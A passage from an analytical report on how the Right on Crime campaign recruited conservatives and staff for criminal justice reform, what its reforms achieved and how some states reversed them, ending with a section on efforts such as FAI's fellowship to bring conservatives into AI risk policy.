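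Gingrich's later work is better documented. He and Nolan published an article in The Washington Post in January 2011, about three weeks after the launch. He later wrote another with the donor B. Wayne Hughes in the Los Angeles Times. In March 2015 he and Nolan hosted a large conference on criminal justice with Van Jones, a liberal activist, and the Democratic consultant Donna Brazile. Steinberg says Gingrich had introduced Nolan to Jones. Gingrich had become a recruiter himself, which supports Dagan and Teles's view that each new member made the group better at attracting others.

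Of the five early allies whose reasons Dagan and Teles discuss most, only Norquist and Gingrich had to change sides. Viguerie had long opposed the death penalty. Keene had long thought that conservatives overreacted to liberal sympathy for criminals, and since the 1990s he had worked on civil liberties with the Constitution Project, which a liberal activist had founded to find common ground between left and right. His son's ten-year sentence for a road-rage shooting also gave him a personal reason. Edwin Meese was already worried about the growth of federal criminal law and was an early critic of mandatory minimum sentences. Much of Nolan's recruiting was finding conservatives who already had doubts and showing them that others did too.

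### Why conservatives listened

Of the several things the main recruiters had in common, Dagan and Teles think ideological credibility was probably the most important. Colson's came from his views on abortion, and Nolan's from his record in the Assembly. When Nolan testified in June 2009 in support of a Democratic senator's proposal for a national commission on criminal justice, he began by telling the senators that he had led the Assembly's Republicans, fought on crime issues and sponsored a victims' bill of rights (Nolan 2009, *Testimony of Pat Nolan*).

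Nolan also relied on friends who had known him for decades and would hear him out on a subject they disliked. He kept up those friendships during his sentence, when a group of political friends visited him regularly and his wife sent his newsletter to about 2,000 supporters. The newsletter may help explain why a racketeering conviction did not end his influence.

Colson and Nolan could also explain their change of mind through what had happened to them in prison. Dagan and Teles argue that a convincing personal story protected them from the suspicion that liberals had bought their support. Nolan was also hard to dismiss because he had built prisons as a politician. An opponent could still have said that, as a felon, he had an obvious grudge against prosecutors, but his friends evidently did not see it that way. Others in the movement had similar histories, including David Safavian, a former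 Bush administration official with a federal conviction who went on to direct Nolan's center at the American Conservative Union Foundation.

The last quality was patience. Colson founded Prison Fellowship in 1976, and Nolan had worked on policy for fourteen years when the Statement appeared. In about 2005 a friend asked Nolan to meet an Orthodox Jewish family whose father was about to enter federal prison and who worried about whether he could keep kosher there. Nolan met them at an airport near Washington, prayed with them and explained how to send a box for Passover. In 2016 he saw Donald Trump introduce his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, on television, and recognized Kushner as one of the family's sons. Kushner worked with him in the White House on what became the First Step Act. According to Steinberg, Kushner admitted that criminal justice had not been on the new administration's agenda.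 As an adviser to the president, Kushner could do more for a bill than any signatory, but no campaign could have planned for Nolan to meet him that way.

These qualities come from a single successful case, so it's hard to tell which were essential. Julie Stewart, who left the Cato Institute and founded Families Against Mandatory Minimums in 1992, is a partial comparison. She was as patient as Nolan, but as a libertarian she lacked standing in the conservative movement, and patience alone did not get her very far. Congress slightly eased federal drug sentences in response to her work, which she found far harder than she had expected. Colson had every quality on the list, but conservatives still treated his views on prisons as eccentric for years, because even the best messenger could not persuade them until crime fell.

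### The paid staff

The campaign collected signatures much more easily than it built a staff. People from think tanks in 14 states had signed the Statement by March 2011, but in late 2012 Levin was still the State Policy Network's only full-time crime analyst, by Washington Monthly's count. So almost all of those think tanks had someone who endorsed the idea but nobody paid to work on it full time.

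The magazine's count may be slightly low. Vikrant Reddy, a lawyer and former Cato research assistant, managed the 2010 launch as a senior policy analyst at TPPF, according to the Federalist Society's *Vikrant Reddy*. A TPPF staff profile still described him as coordinating the campaign in 2014, though he may also have worked on other subjects in 2012. The whole network therefore had at most a couple of specialists when the campaign was two years old.

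TPPF added staff over the next few years. Right on Crime introduced Sarah Rumpf, a lawyer and campaign strategist, to run communications, and Derek Cohen, a doctoral student in criminology, as a policy analyst. TPPF later promoted Levin to vice president, Cohen from deputy director to director of the campaign, and Joe Luppino-Esposito, another lawyer, to manager of federal work.

The table lists the careers that are easiest to follow. It includes Michael Hough, who held a key post but did not work for TPPF.

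| Person | Earlier work | Work on criminal justice reform | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Levin | Lawyer, federal appeals clerk | Started TPPF's program in 2005 and conceived Right on Crime | Chief policy counsel, Council on Criminal Justice |
| Vikrant Reddy | Cato research assistant, lawyer | Managed the 2010 launch | Senior fellow, Stand Together Trust |
| Derek Cohen | Criminology researcher | Analyst, deputy director, then director | Chief policy and research officer, TPPF |
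| Brett Tolman | Senate lawyer, US attorney for Utah | Signatory, then executive director | Same, with a post at the America First Policy Institute |
| Rachel Wright | Prosecutor, Senate lawyer | National policy director | Same |
| Nikki Pressley | TPPF intern | Texas director and chief of staff | Deputy director, Right on Crime |
| Michael Hough | Legislative aide | Ran a task force for conservative state legislators | Immigration lobbyist, NumbersUSA Action |

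Rumpf and Luppino-Esposito bring the number of named staff at the campaign or its host center to eight, compared with roughly 87 signatories. The real number of staff is higher, since announcements and profiles tend to omit junior employees and people who left quietly. Six of the eight were lawyers, and only Cohen had trained as a criminologist.

None of the early staff seems to have needed persuading. Cohen was writing a dissertation on the long-term costs and results of prison programs when TPPF hired him. Rumpf had managed the re-election campaign of a Florida prosecutor and admired that office's programs for first-time offenders. Reddy came from Cato, which had criticized the drug war for years. TPPF could hire staff who already agreed with it and were willing to work on the subject every day, while Nolan needed signatories whose agreement would surprise other conservatives, and these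 were seldom the same people.

Tolman is the clearest exception. He had been chief counsel for crime and terrorism on the Senate Judiciary Committee and then the chief federal prosecutor in Utah. He signed the Statement, led the campaign's project on prosecutors for two years and then became executive director, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Brett Tolman to Head TPPF's Right on Crime*. He could both vouch for the policy and work on it. But he had spent years on criminal law before he signed, so the Statement did not bring him into the field.

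### Where the staff went

Most of the early staff whose careers are known kept working on criminal justice. Levin left TPPF in January 2021 (Council on Criminal Justice 2021) for the Council on Criminal Justice, a national organization that brings together experts from left and right. There he helped write the bipartisan principles that Right on Crime endorsed after the 2024 election. He also remained a senior adviser to Right on Crime, according to the Federalist Society's *Marc Levin*. By 2015 Reddy had moved to a think tank backed by the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, and he still specializes in criminal justice at Stand Together Trust, part of Koch's network. So the conservative side of the field kept them both, and other organizations gained analysts whose early experience TPPF had paid for.

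Others rose to more general jobs. Cohen now oversees all of TPPF's research. He still leads its criminal justice work and is also its main researcher on firearms, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Derek M. Cohen*. Brooke Rollins, TPPF's president at the launch, joined the Trump White House in 2018, later founded the America First Policy Institute and became secretary of agriculture in 2025. Tolman chairs the institute's work on government weaponization, the use of criminal law against political opponents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Brett L. Tolman* (2025). A think tank can place sympathetic people in government this way, but they will have many other duties there.

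Hough's career shows how useful a well-placed employee can be to a cause, and how easily the cause can lose one. In 2007 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators that distributes model bills, hired him to run its criminal justice task force. ALEC had promoted mandatory minimum sentences and private prisons in the 1990s. Nolan, a friend of Hough's, soon persuaded ALEC to endorse the Second Chance Act. Within a few years Hough, Nolan and Jerry Madden had ALEC distributing model bills based on Pew's proposals.

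In 2012 ALEC faced a public backlash over the "stand your ground" self-defense laws that the same task force had promoted. It announced that it would disband the task force, but then kept it to work only on sentencing reform. Hough said the task force had dropped its old bills on mandatory minimums and private prisons. As one well-placed employee, he had helped reverse the position of an organization that legislators across the country relied on. By then he had won a seat in the Maryland legislature, where he stayed until 2023, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Michael J. Hough*. Lester (2024) reported in *Former state sen. joins conservative immigration group* that he then became chief of staff to a West Virginia congressman, and in 2024 joined NumbersUSA Action, which campaigns on immigration.

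The campaign's current leaders have more direct experience than its founders did. Wright was an assistant solicitor general in Kentucky and a lawyer for Senator Chuck Grassley on the Judiciary Committee, according to The Org's *Rachel Wright*. Pressley started at TPPF as an intern with degrees in family science and educational psychology, and Right on Crime's *Nikki Pressley* describes her rise from policy analyst to deputy director. She is the best documented case of TPPF training someone from the start of a career.

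### Who knew the details

The leading conservative reformers studied sentencing closely, but Dagan and Teles found that they were not specialists in it. One exception was Dan Van Ness, a legal aid lawyer from Chicago. Colson recruited him, and he helped set up groups of volunteer experts in several states. In his 1986 book *Crime and Its Victims*, Van Ness argued that criminal justice should attend to the harm done to victims and let offenders make amends. These ideas gave conservatives their own theory of punishment. They became part of the restorative justice movement, and the Statement's passages on restitution resemble them. Signatories such as George Kelling and John DiIulio were scholars of crime, but the campaign wanted their names more than their research.

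Conservatives lacked people who could do the statistical work behind justice reinvestment. Pew, the Council of State Governments, and the Vera Institute of Justice (a research and reform group) did that work, so Levin could write an article or brief a legislator in another state without designing that state's reforms himself. Pew also advised the Republican and Democratic sponsors of a federal prison bill in 2015.

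Without this help, the campaign would have needed many more specialists or had little to offer a legislator who liked its principles and asked what to do next. The arrangement worked because there were already sentencing experts outside the conservative movement. It also gave conservative think tanks less reason to train experts of their own, which may be why so many signed up before hiring anyone.

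## What the campaign changed and where it met limits

Several Republican states changed their prison laws soon after Right on Crime's launch, with trusted conservatives vouching for reform and outside experts designing it. The laws dealt mainly with minor offenses, and after 2020 some of the same states reversed course.

### Spread after 2010

Georgia started in 2011 with reforms more ambitious than those in Texas, according to Reason, and North Carolina, Mississippi and Ohio also passed large reform packages. In general, the new laws lowered penalties for nonviolent crimes, sent more drug offenders to drug courts and handled many probation and parole violations without prison. Some let prisoners earn earlier release through good behavior, or loosened "truth in sentencing" rules, which make prisoners serve most of their terms.

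National conservative organizations also shifted toward reform. ALEC's switch from "three strikes" laws to Pew's recommendations mattered because, as Dagan and Teles explain, state legislators with few resources look to ALEC for the approved conservative position on a subject. The 2012 platform endorsed rehabilitation, and the Republican National Committee also passed a resolution supporting "reforms for nonviolent offenders", as Teles recalled in November 2016 in Cato Unbound's *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right*. In 2015 Right on Crime joined the Coalition for Public Safety, which brought conservative groups together with the ACLU and the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Koch Industries and the Arnold, MacArthur and Ford foundations funded it. Political Research Associates, a left-wing group that studies the American right, judged that the coalition had mostly done "genial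 public relations".

The best count of Republican reform bills covers 14 southern states. In *Republican Support for Criminal Justice Reform in the South*, Bable, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found that Republicans there introduced 1,330 such bills between 2000 and May 2025, and that 472 became law. Changes to sentencing made up 18 percent of the new laws, and measures to help people leaving prison or to clear their records made up almost as many. The researchers were Princeton students working at the request of the ACLU of Louisiana, which had an interest in showing that Republicans support reform. They did not count the harsher laws that the same legislatures passed, and they gave a bill on prison conditions the same weight as one that shortened thousands of sentences. Their count also includes bills from the ten years before Right on Crime's launch.

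Several people from the campaign helped to pass the First Step Act of 2018. Nolan worked on it with Jared Kushner. In August 2018 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, attacked the proposed sentencing changes in The Wall Street Journal. Brett Tolman, who now runs Right on Crime, wrote a reply with John Malcolm, then a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, according to Malcolm's *More on Criminal Justice Reform* (2018). According to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2023), the law drew on reforms in conservative states and had the support of 264 Republicans in Congress. But the Koch family's political network had also worked on the bill for years, according to Weigel's *Donald Trump used to brag about the First Step Act* (2023), so the campaign was one of several groups pushing it.

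### How much the campaign caused

The Texas Public Policy Foundation says Right on Crime "led the way" in bringing conservative reforms to the rest of the country. Some left-wing critics give the campaign even more credit. Inquest's *Mass Incarceration on the Cheap*, an extract from a 2022 book, attributes the 2007 Texas decision to pressure from Right on Crime, although the campaign launched three years later. The extract also says that thirty states have since followed Texas.

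The dates suggest that the campaign played a smaller role. *Ending Mass Incarceration* (Austin, Cadora and colleagues, 2013) lists 18 states that had passed justice reinvestment laws. Eight had done so before 2009, starting with Connecticut in 2004, so the method was spreading before the campaign existed.

Legislatures had also begun to pass more lenient laws in general. The sociologist Katherine Beckett and two colleagues studied state laws from 2000 to 2013. After 2007, lenient provisions outnumbered punitive ones by nearly three to one, according to a summary in The Society Pages. Brazeal (2025), in a review of Beckett's book *Ending Mass Incarceration*, reports that her later study of sentencing laws from 2007 to 2016 found that lenient changes outnumbered harsher ones fairly consistently across all fifty states. A campaign aimed at conservatives cannot explain why Democratic states changed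 too.

Money is the most common alternative explanation. In *Humonetarianism* (2010), the law professor Hadar Aviram uses that word for a new way of talking about prisons that is bipartisan, driven by cost and focused on short-term emergencies. Aviram's later book, *Cheap on Crime*, uses Right on Crime as an example, along with a California campaign against the death penalty that told its volunteers to talk about the expense and avoid human rights. Scott-Hayward (2015), in a review of *Cheap on Crime*, objected that Aviram had neglected conservatives such as Nolan, who gave "human dignity" as their motive. Dagan and Teles (2014), in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom*, add that Texas acted before the recession, with a healthy budget surplus. So conservatives did not need a budget crisis to change their minds, though Craddick still objected to the price of new prisons.

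The need to save money also doesn't determine what a state will cut. In Cato Unbound's *Wrong on Crime* (2016), the political scientist Marie Gottschalk observes that many states saved money by reducing programs, health care and meals for prisoners, while holding about as many people as before. Texas had done something similar in 2003. The conservative case for treatment and supervision may have persuaded some legislators to save money that way instead, which would be a real effect of the campaign.

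Falling crime and free expert help also came before the campaign. A state applied for the help, and in about six months analysts studied its prison population and gave officials recommendations to turn into a bill. Pew sent Madden to speak in the states where its analysts were working, so states often got the conservative argument and the expertise together, and their effects are hard to separate. Other groups also vouched for reform. In 2010 the Constitution Project sent Republican candidates for governor a letter, endorsed by Nolan and Keene, that warned them against tough-on-crime rhetoric and offered technical help.

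Some of the better evidence of conservative influence comes from liberal civil rights and civil liberties activists in Texas and Georgia. Teles reports that they credit conservative reformers with breakthroughs the activists could not have achieved on their own. They had little reason to exaggerate, but their praise covers legislators and other allies as well as Right on Crime. The campaign most likely made reform easier to pass in Republican states that already had other reasons to consider it, though nobody has measured by how much.

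### Fewer prisoners, or fewer than forecast

Austin and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop justice reinvestment, thought Pew and its partners had weakened it. They compared prison populations in the eight states with early laws to those in all the other states and found little reduction in either group. Populations in the other states began a slight decline in 2009, while those in the early eight did not. The table shows the states with the largest reductions, with Texas for comparison.

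| State | Change in prison population | Reasons given by Austin and colleagues | Justice reinvestment law before 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | down nearly 25% | Fewer felony arrests and more sentences without prison in New York City | No |
| New Jersey | down nearly 25% | More parole after lawsuits, lighter drug sentences, fewer parole revocations | No |
| Michigan | down 17% | Sentencing changes, more parole, fewer parole revocations | No |
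| Rhode Island | down about 17% | More time off for completing programs, parole changes, fewer admissions | Yes |
| California | down 13% | Payments to encourage probation, and a federal court order | No |
| Texas, 2006–2011 | up 0.1% or 2.4%, depending on the source | Fewer admissions and more parole than forecast | Yes |

Gottschalk makes the same point about New York, New Jersey and California, which she calls "deep blue" states.

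The comparison is somewhat unfair to the early states, as Austin and colleagues concede. Many of these states sought help because they expected their prison populations to grow rapidly, so holding steady may have been an achievement. The Council of State Governments reasoned this way when it credited justice reinvestment with preventing an increase of more than 45,000 prisoners in 11 states. But most of that number came from Nevada, Kansas, Texas and Arizona, whose prison populations had not fallen, and the calculation assumed that the old forecasts were right. In North Carolina, supporters of reform predicted about 3,600 fewer prisoners than a 2010 forecast had projected. A later forecast without the new law was almost the same as one with it.

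Dagan and Teles answered that the reforms had still greatly improved the direction of policy in the states that tried them. Teles also pointed out to liberals who looked to New York and California for a model that Democrats fully controlled only eight states in late 2016. Those states and Washington, D.C., held 343,722 people in prisons and jails, while the other states held 1.71 million. Releasing all 343,722 would have cut the total by only about a sixth.

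### What the critics say reform left alone

Gottschalk calls the people who benefited the "nons", meaning those convicted of nonserious, nonviolent and nonsexual crimes. In 2013, people whose main offense was violent made up about 54 percent of state prisoners, and drug offenders about 16 percent, according to Prison Legal News' *Are We There Yet*. Beckett found that a clear majority of the lenient laws covered only nonviolent offenses, and that most new laws on drug-dealing penalties raised those penalties. For this reason, *The End of an Era* (Beckett, Reosti and Knaphus, 2016) refused to call the change a "paradigm shift". Its review of 163 newspaper articles on reform found only two mentions of policies meant to help people convicted of violent crimes.

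Beckett also compares the number of prisoners with the number of serious crimes. Between 2007 and 2018 imprisonment per person fell 15 percent, but crime fell further, so by this measure the country became more punitive. However, people stay in prison for years after their crimes, so when crime falls quickly the ratio rises for a while even if no judge becomes harsher. Beckett found that rural counties had the highest prison admission rates from 2011 to 2013, although they had far less crime than large cities. This is more awkward for a conservative campaign, because state legislators could pass a conservative reform while prosecutors and judges in conservative counties went on as before.

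Advocates of small steps hoped they would lead to larger ones. Teles wrote that in Texas and Georgia the appetite for reform "seemed to grow with the eating", and both states passed several rounds of laws. Critics point to West Virginia as a counterexample. In 2012 its Senate unanimously passed a bill to reduce some drug crimes to misdemeanors and replace many arrests with citations, but the bill failed in the House. Local advocates planned to bring it back, but the justice reinvestment experts then recommended better treatment and supervision, which would have left the state with 7,418 prisoners in 2018, against 7,531 in 2012. The experts may have chosen what could pass, but they also displaced a bolder bill that had come close to passing.

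Critics also object to where the savings went. Pennsylvania's 2012 law gave $1 million to a commission for victim services and $400,000 for risk assessment tools for judges. The rest went to local police, probation, parole and the prison department, although crime in the state had fallen 14 percent. Oklahoma's plan included grants for police departments and let prosecutors veto prisoners' requests for shorter sentences. The law that passed in 2012 was weak, and its original supporters soon urged its repeal. Austin and colleagues warn that spending on closer supervision can send more people back to prison, because officers catch more violations.

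The original plan to spend the money saved on prisons in poor neighborhoods had few conservative supporters. In 2011 Norquist appeared at an NAACP event on moving money from prisons to schools. When a television interviewer asked him that evening whether he agreed, he said he favored letting taxpayers keep the money. The neighborhood plan has hardly been tested. Kansas came closest, with a housing project in a part of Wichita that many prisoners came from, but the project stalled.

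Gottschalk's sharpest charge is that leading figures in Right on Crime were among those who pressed states to refuse federal money to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The money, offered under President Obama's health law, could have paid for much of the addiction and mental health treatment that keeps people out of prison. Gottschalk writes that Texas stood to lose $10 billion a year, and she takes the campaigners' opposition as proof that they put ideology before practical results. But if these conservatives had backed a large new public program, they would have lost the reputation that made their support for prison reform useful. Their opposition protected that reputation but left less money for the alternatives to prison they recommended.

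The critics and the reformers disagree about strategy on race. Gottschalk argues that an argument built on cost could not draw on the anger that followed the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Teles worried that the Black Lives Matter movement and the reaction to it were tempting both sides to retreat to their own camps. Some Republican presidential candidates in 2015 treated reform as a way to win over minorities, and Trump's 2020 campaign spent millions on a Super Bowl advertisement about a prisoner he had freed. His share of Black voters rose from 8 percent in 2016 to 12 percent, but he lost the election, and party leaders then had less reason to use the issue.

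### The return of tough on crime

Aviram had predicted in 2010 that harsher policies would return once state finances recovered. By November 2016 Teles was much less hopeful than a year earlier. Murder rates had jumped in many cities, and Trump had campaigned as the candidate of law and order. Two of Trump's Senate allies, Cotton and Jeff Sessions, were leading opponents of sentencing reform. Teles expected Trump to lose and the party to split over crime. He was slightly more optimistic about the states, because he thought Republicans who had voted for reforms were unlikely to abandon them.

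He was wrong on both counts. Trump won, made Sessions attorney general, and signed the First Step Act two years later. In *Are We Still Cheap on Crime*, Aviram (2020) concluded that the movement toward less punishment had slowed in some respects and continued in others. The larger reversal came after 2020, when murders rose sharply and Republicans campaigned against progressive prosecutors and bail reform. In *Zombie politics*, Staudt (2024) reports that prison and jail populations grew in 2022 for the first time in over a decade, partly because courts were working normally again after the pandemic.

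By 2023 the First Step Act had become a liability in the Republican presidential primary. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called it a "jailbreak bill" and promised to repeal it, although he had voted for an earlier version. Mike Pence had attacked Kamala Harris in 2020 for doing nothing about criminal justice reform, but now wanted tougher penalties. Trump rarely mentioned the law, and when Fox News asked him about sentencing he talked about executing drug dealers. Only Senator Tim Scott defended it. The Justice Department had found that 12.4 percent of people released under the law committed new offenses, compared with 43 percent of all former federal prisoners. This comparison makes the law look better than it should, because the law favored prisoners whom officials judged less likely to reoffend, but the figures do not support the claim that the law had raised crime.

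Louisiana then reversed its 2017 reforms, although the state auditor had reported in February 2024 that they had reduced the prison population, raised the share of prisoners held for violent crimes, and saved $152.7 million. Governor Jeff Landry called a special session that year, in which legislators abolished parole and cut the time prisoners could earn off their sentences. Reason's *Red States Are Reversing Criminal Justice Reform* reports that Right on Crime urged legislators to consider the auditor's findings, without success. They passed the new laws before budget analysts could work out the cost. Kentucky's legislature overrode its Democratic governor to pass measures that included a wider definition of violent offenders and mandatory life without parole for a third violent felony. One estimate put the cost of those two changes at more than $800 million over ten years.

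These votes are strong evidence against relying on cost arguments. Louisiana's legislators chose the more expensive policy even though they had a favorable audit and a conservative organization had asked them to read it. The reversal also differed from Aviram's prediction, because its supporters justified it by citing rising crime. Landry used figures for 2021 and 2022 and left out the large fall in murders in New Orleans and Baton Rouge in 2023.

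Reform continued in some states. In 2024 Kansas legislators voted unanimously to limit the seizure of property by police, and Arizona ended court fees for juveniles. *Driven by Compassion, Fiscal Conservatism, and Community Safety* describes support in Republican states as remarkably robust, though its publisher, Arnold Ventures, funds the cause and has a stake in saying so. Lartey (2026), in *'Willie Horton' Is Back. Criminal Justice Reform Never Left*, reported in October that legislators in both parties were still passing reforms, even as Trump compared a murder in North Carolina to the Horton case to attack Roy Cooper, the state's former governor and a Democrat running for the Senate. There was no evidence that Cooper's policies had led to the suspect's release. Legislators can evidently pass reforms quietly during loud campaigns against crime, but in Louisiana and Kentucky such campaigns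 quickly overwhelmed reform.

### Right on Crime today

Most of the campaign's institutions and people have stayed, including TPPF, Tolman and Levin. The list of signatories is slightly longer than in 2015, so few seem to have withdrawn, though staying on a list takes no effort. During the 2022 election campaign, Tolman told The New American, a right-wing magazine, that as many people wanted reform as before, but "their voices are quiet now". Other allies drifted away. By 2023 the Koch network was paying for advertisements against Trump, and reformers told Weigel that their coalition was weaker than in 2018. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still defended the First Step Act on its fifth anniversary.

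Some conservatives now attack the campaign directly. TheBlaze's *Why is the GOP still pushing the left's decarceration agenda* criticized a parole expansion that Right on Crime had championed. Faria (2026), in *Career criminals roaming free is even a problem in deep-red Texas*, called for a national movement to undo the past decade's reforms and used Texas, the campaign's home state, as the example. Texas had already toughened its laws. In December 2025 Governor Greg Abbott celebrated a program against repeat offenders and what he called the strongest bail package in history.

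Right on Crime's work in Texas has changed accordingly. For the 2025 session Right on Crime asked legislators to concentrate on the most dangerous criminals, support the police and keep the justice system from being "weaponized" against the public. Its agenda for the session that opens in January 2027 has three items:

- Prosecutors would have to show grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring charges, any evidence that points to innocence.
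- The state insurance department would regulate bail bondsmen, who post bail for defendants in return for a fee.
- The state would set up a system for dealing with prosecutors who fail to pursue serious crimes.

The first item follows from the suspicion of prosecutors that Nolan acquired in his own case. The third would probably put more people in prison, and TPPF describes it in its version of the agenda as reining in "rogue prosecutors". None of the items would shorten sentences or move money from prisons to treatment. Right on Crime now describes its purpose as "fewer victims, less crime, and safer communities", whereas in 2010 it also listed smaller government and taxpayer savings among its main aims. According to The Cannon Online, it is one of ten TPPF campaigns for the session, with others on border security, election integrity and Islamist radicalization.

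## How conservatives are being recruited into AI risk policy now

Right on Crime could hire people who already agreed with it, but AI risk groups have far fewer conservatives to hire because the field developed among people who are mostly on the left. Since 2025, several groups have tried to change this by training policy staff, spending money on sympathetic Republicans and collecting signatures from conservatives.

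### How few conservatives there are

Much of the work on AI risk comes from two overlapping communities. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Effective altruists look for the causes where money and effort do the most good, and many count AI among those causes.

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that two of the effective altruists and four of the alignment researchers called themselves conservative. Those six people were about 1.6 percent of respondents, which is why the company later said that over 98 percent were not conservative. About 80 percent of the effective altruists and 55 percent of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent.

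AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. A conservative who worries about AI but never visits those sites had almost no chance of taking part. It also did not set out to survey policy analysts or legislative staff, the people who matter most here. The "not conservative" category includes libertarians, centrists and people who wrote in their own label.

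A larger survey that year, of 2,078 effective altruists, reported some of these groups separately. In it, 4.5 percent called themselves right-leaning and 7.3 percent libertarian, while 70 percent leaned left. Right on Crime also drew on libertarians, such as Vikrant Reddy, who came from the Cato Institute, so the combined figure of about 12 percent is the fairer comparison. Both surveys relied on volunteers. They are good evidence that conservatives are scarce where AI safety groups usually look for staff, but they don't show that conservatives elsewhere are unconcerned about AI.

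*Making a conservative case for alignment*, which AE Studio staff published after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, describes their months of meetings with Republican congressional staff, think tank researchers and representatives of the House task force on AI. The AE Studio staff began with basics such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, then described security holes at leading AI companies and Chinese theft of American research. They held back specific proposals until their listeners had absorbed this, and found that the listeners then suggested remedies themselves, including more money for the government institute that tests AI models.

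Nolan had worked in much the same way, asking old friends for advice before asking for their agreement. AE Studio said it was well received because people saw it as part of the group, and it called for "more genuine conservatives" to do this work instead of people pretending to be conservative. But the company was describing its own work, and it named no lawmaker who changed a vote. It was also asking for public money for unconventional alignment research, which it does itself. Its staff acknowledged this overlap and said it had made them hesitate to ask.

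### The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology think tank in Washington, runs the program that comes closest to recruiting policy talent. Its first round began with a reception on 13 June 2025, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship Reception*, and ended on 25 July after six weeks. Later rounds have lasted eight weeks. The third, in summer 2026, had 20 fellows, and applications for a fourth closed that October.

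The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* is for people who already work in policy, and they keep their jobs while taking part. Each week they meet an invited expert for 90 minutes over lunch or dinner. They also do some reading, go on a weekend retreat and write a two-page policy memo with a mentor's help. FAI pays for meals and the retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend, so stipends for a full round cost at most $30,000. Applicants need no technical background.

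The six topics are:

- the basics of AI
- national security and defense
- energy supply
- competition with China, including computer chips and export controls
- the labor market
- "safety and family", which FAI describes as AI's effect on children and the family

No session is devoted to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control, though fellows may well discuss misuse under national security. The program recruits conservatives into AI policy, only some of which concerns AI risk.

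The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) renamed the program the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for the winter 2027 round. The length and stipend are the same, and so are the topics, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The title no longer includes the word "conservative", but the description of who should apply still does. FAI now also invites people in the technology industry who want to move into policy, so the program would bring in some new people as well as inform those already in Washington. The advertised speakers are the chief technology officer of Palantir (a data and defense company), a National Security Council official responsible for cybersecurity, a director at the Institute for Progress (a think tank that works on innovation), and FAI's own Samuel Hammond. None of them works for an AI safety organization.

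Judging by FAI's other work, a fellow could come away convinced that some of AI's dangers are severe and that most of the proposed laws are a mistake. In 2026 FAI's president, Zach Graves, and two colleagues led an open letter, signed by the heads of major AI companies, asking Congress to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' requests. They argued that a lack of knowledge has kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons, and that AI may change that. FAI's scholars have also pressed for voluntary government testing of the strongest models, and one of them, Dean Ball, has argued against any licensing requirement. In the same months FAI started a legal project to defend AI from "government overreach".

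FAI says the fellowship is fully funded, but its program description does not name the funder. Open Philanthropy backed the think tank's earlier AI work. It recommended $552,500 for policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety, according to its *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*. It added a closing "exit grant" of $423,500 in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024). The total of $976,000 is close to what Open Philanthropy gave Nolan's center, but FAI's fellowship began almost a year after the exit grant. If Open Philanthropy's money helped the fellowship, it did so by building up the think tank beforehand.

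### Where the fellows work

FAI lists 38 fellows from its first two rounds with their employers. Grouping them by type of employer gives the following.

| Employer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress and congressional committees | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Executive branch and other federal bodies | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Companies, universities and state government | 4 | 1 | 5 |
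| **Total** | **18** | **20** | **38** |

The fellowship has reached people who can use what they learn. Three fellows work for the Senate Commerce Committee, and others work for senators including Josh Hawley, Todd Young and Eric Schmitt. The fellows far outnumber Right on Crime's known staff, but that staff worked on criminal justice for a living, while for most of the fellows AI is one subject among many. Only four of the 38 have "AI" in their job titles.

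The list also isn't evidence that the fellowship got anyone a job, because applicants usually had one already. Shea Throckmorton, for example, was running the AI campaign at the America First Policy Institute in October 2025, before joining the winter 2026 round. The clearest sign of someone moving up is at the Foundation for American Innovation itself. Emerson Alden is listed as a research intern, and by mid-2026 was a research fellow and had co-written a report on industrial robots, according to the foundation. That is a start to a policy career, though the report is about industrial competition, not severe harm from AI.

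FAI also develops talent through the AI Policy Leadership Network, which it started in 2026 with the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. Nearly 40 people from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry joined the first group. They traveled to San Francisco to meet AI developers and were due to attend private dinners in Washington. The network is not limited to conservatives, so conservatives who take part meet peers from outside the movement.

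The other is a mentoring stream at MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Hammond offers fellows one to two hours of individual mentoring a week on AI policy. One of the seven example projects in MATS's *FAI AI Team* is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". The others include designing outside audits of AI companies, preparing for AI-driven cyberattacks and limiting concentrations of power. Hammond looks for good writers with some grounding in policy and economics, and does not require them to be conservative. The stream brings people from the AI safety field into a right-of-center think tank, which is the opposite direction from the fellowship, though one of them might then work on finding conservatives. It is not clear whether anyone has taken up that project.

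### Conservative institutions build their own teams

Several organizations with the kind of conservative reputation that TPPF lent Right on Crime now host work on AI policy. The America First Policy Institute, which Brooke Rollins founded after running TPPF, announced an AI team in October 2025. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) lists Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, as chair, Throckmorton as campaign director, and Ball as a visiting fellow, along with a policy director. A month later the institute announced a $10 million, three-year AI initiative, which it called the conservative movement's largest investment in the subject (America First Policy Institute, 2025). It presented the plan as in line with the Trump administration's work on AI.

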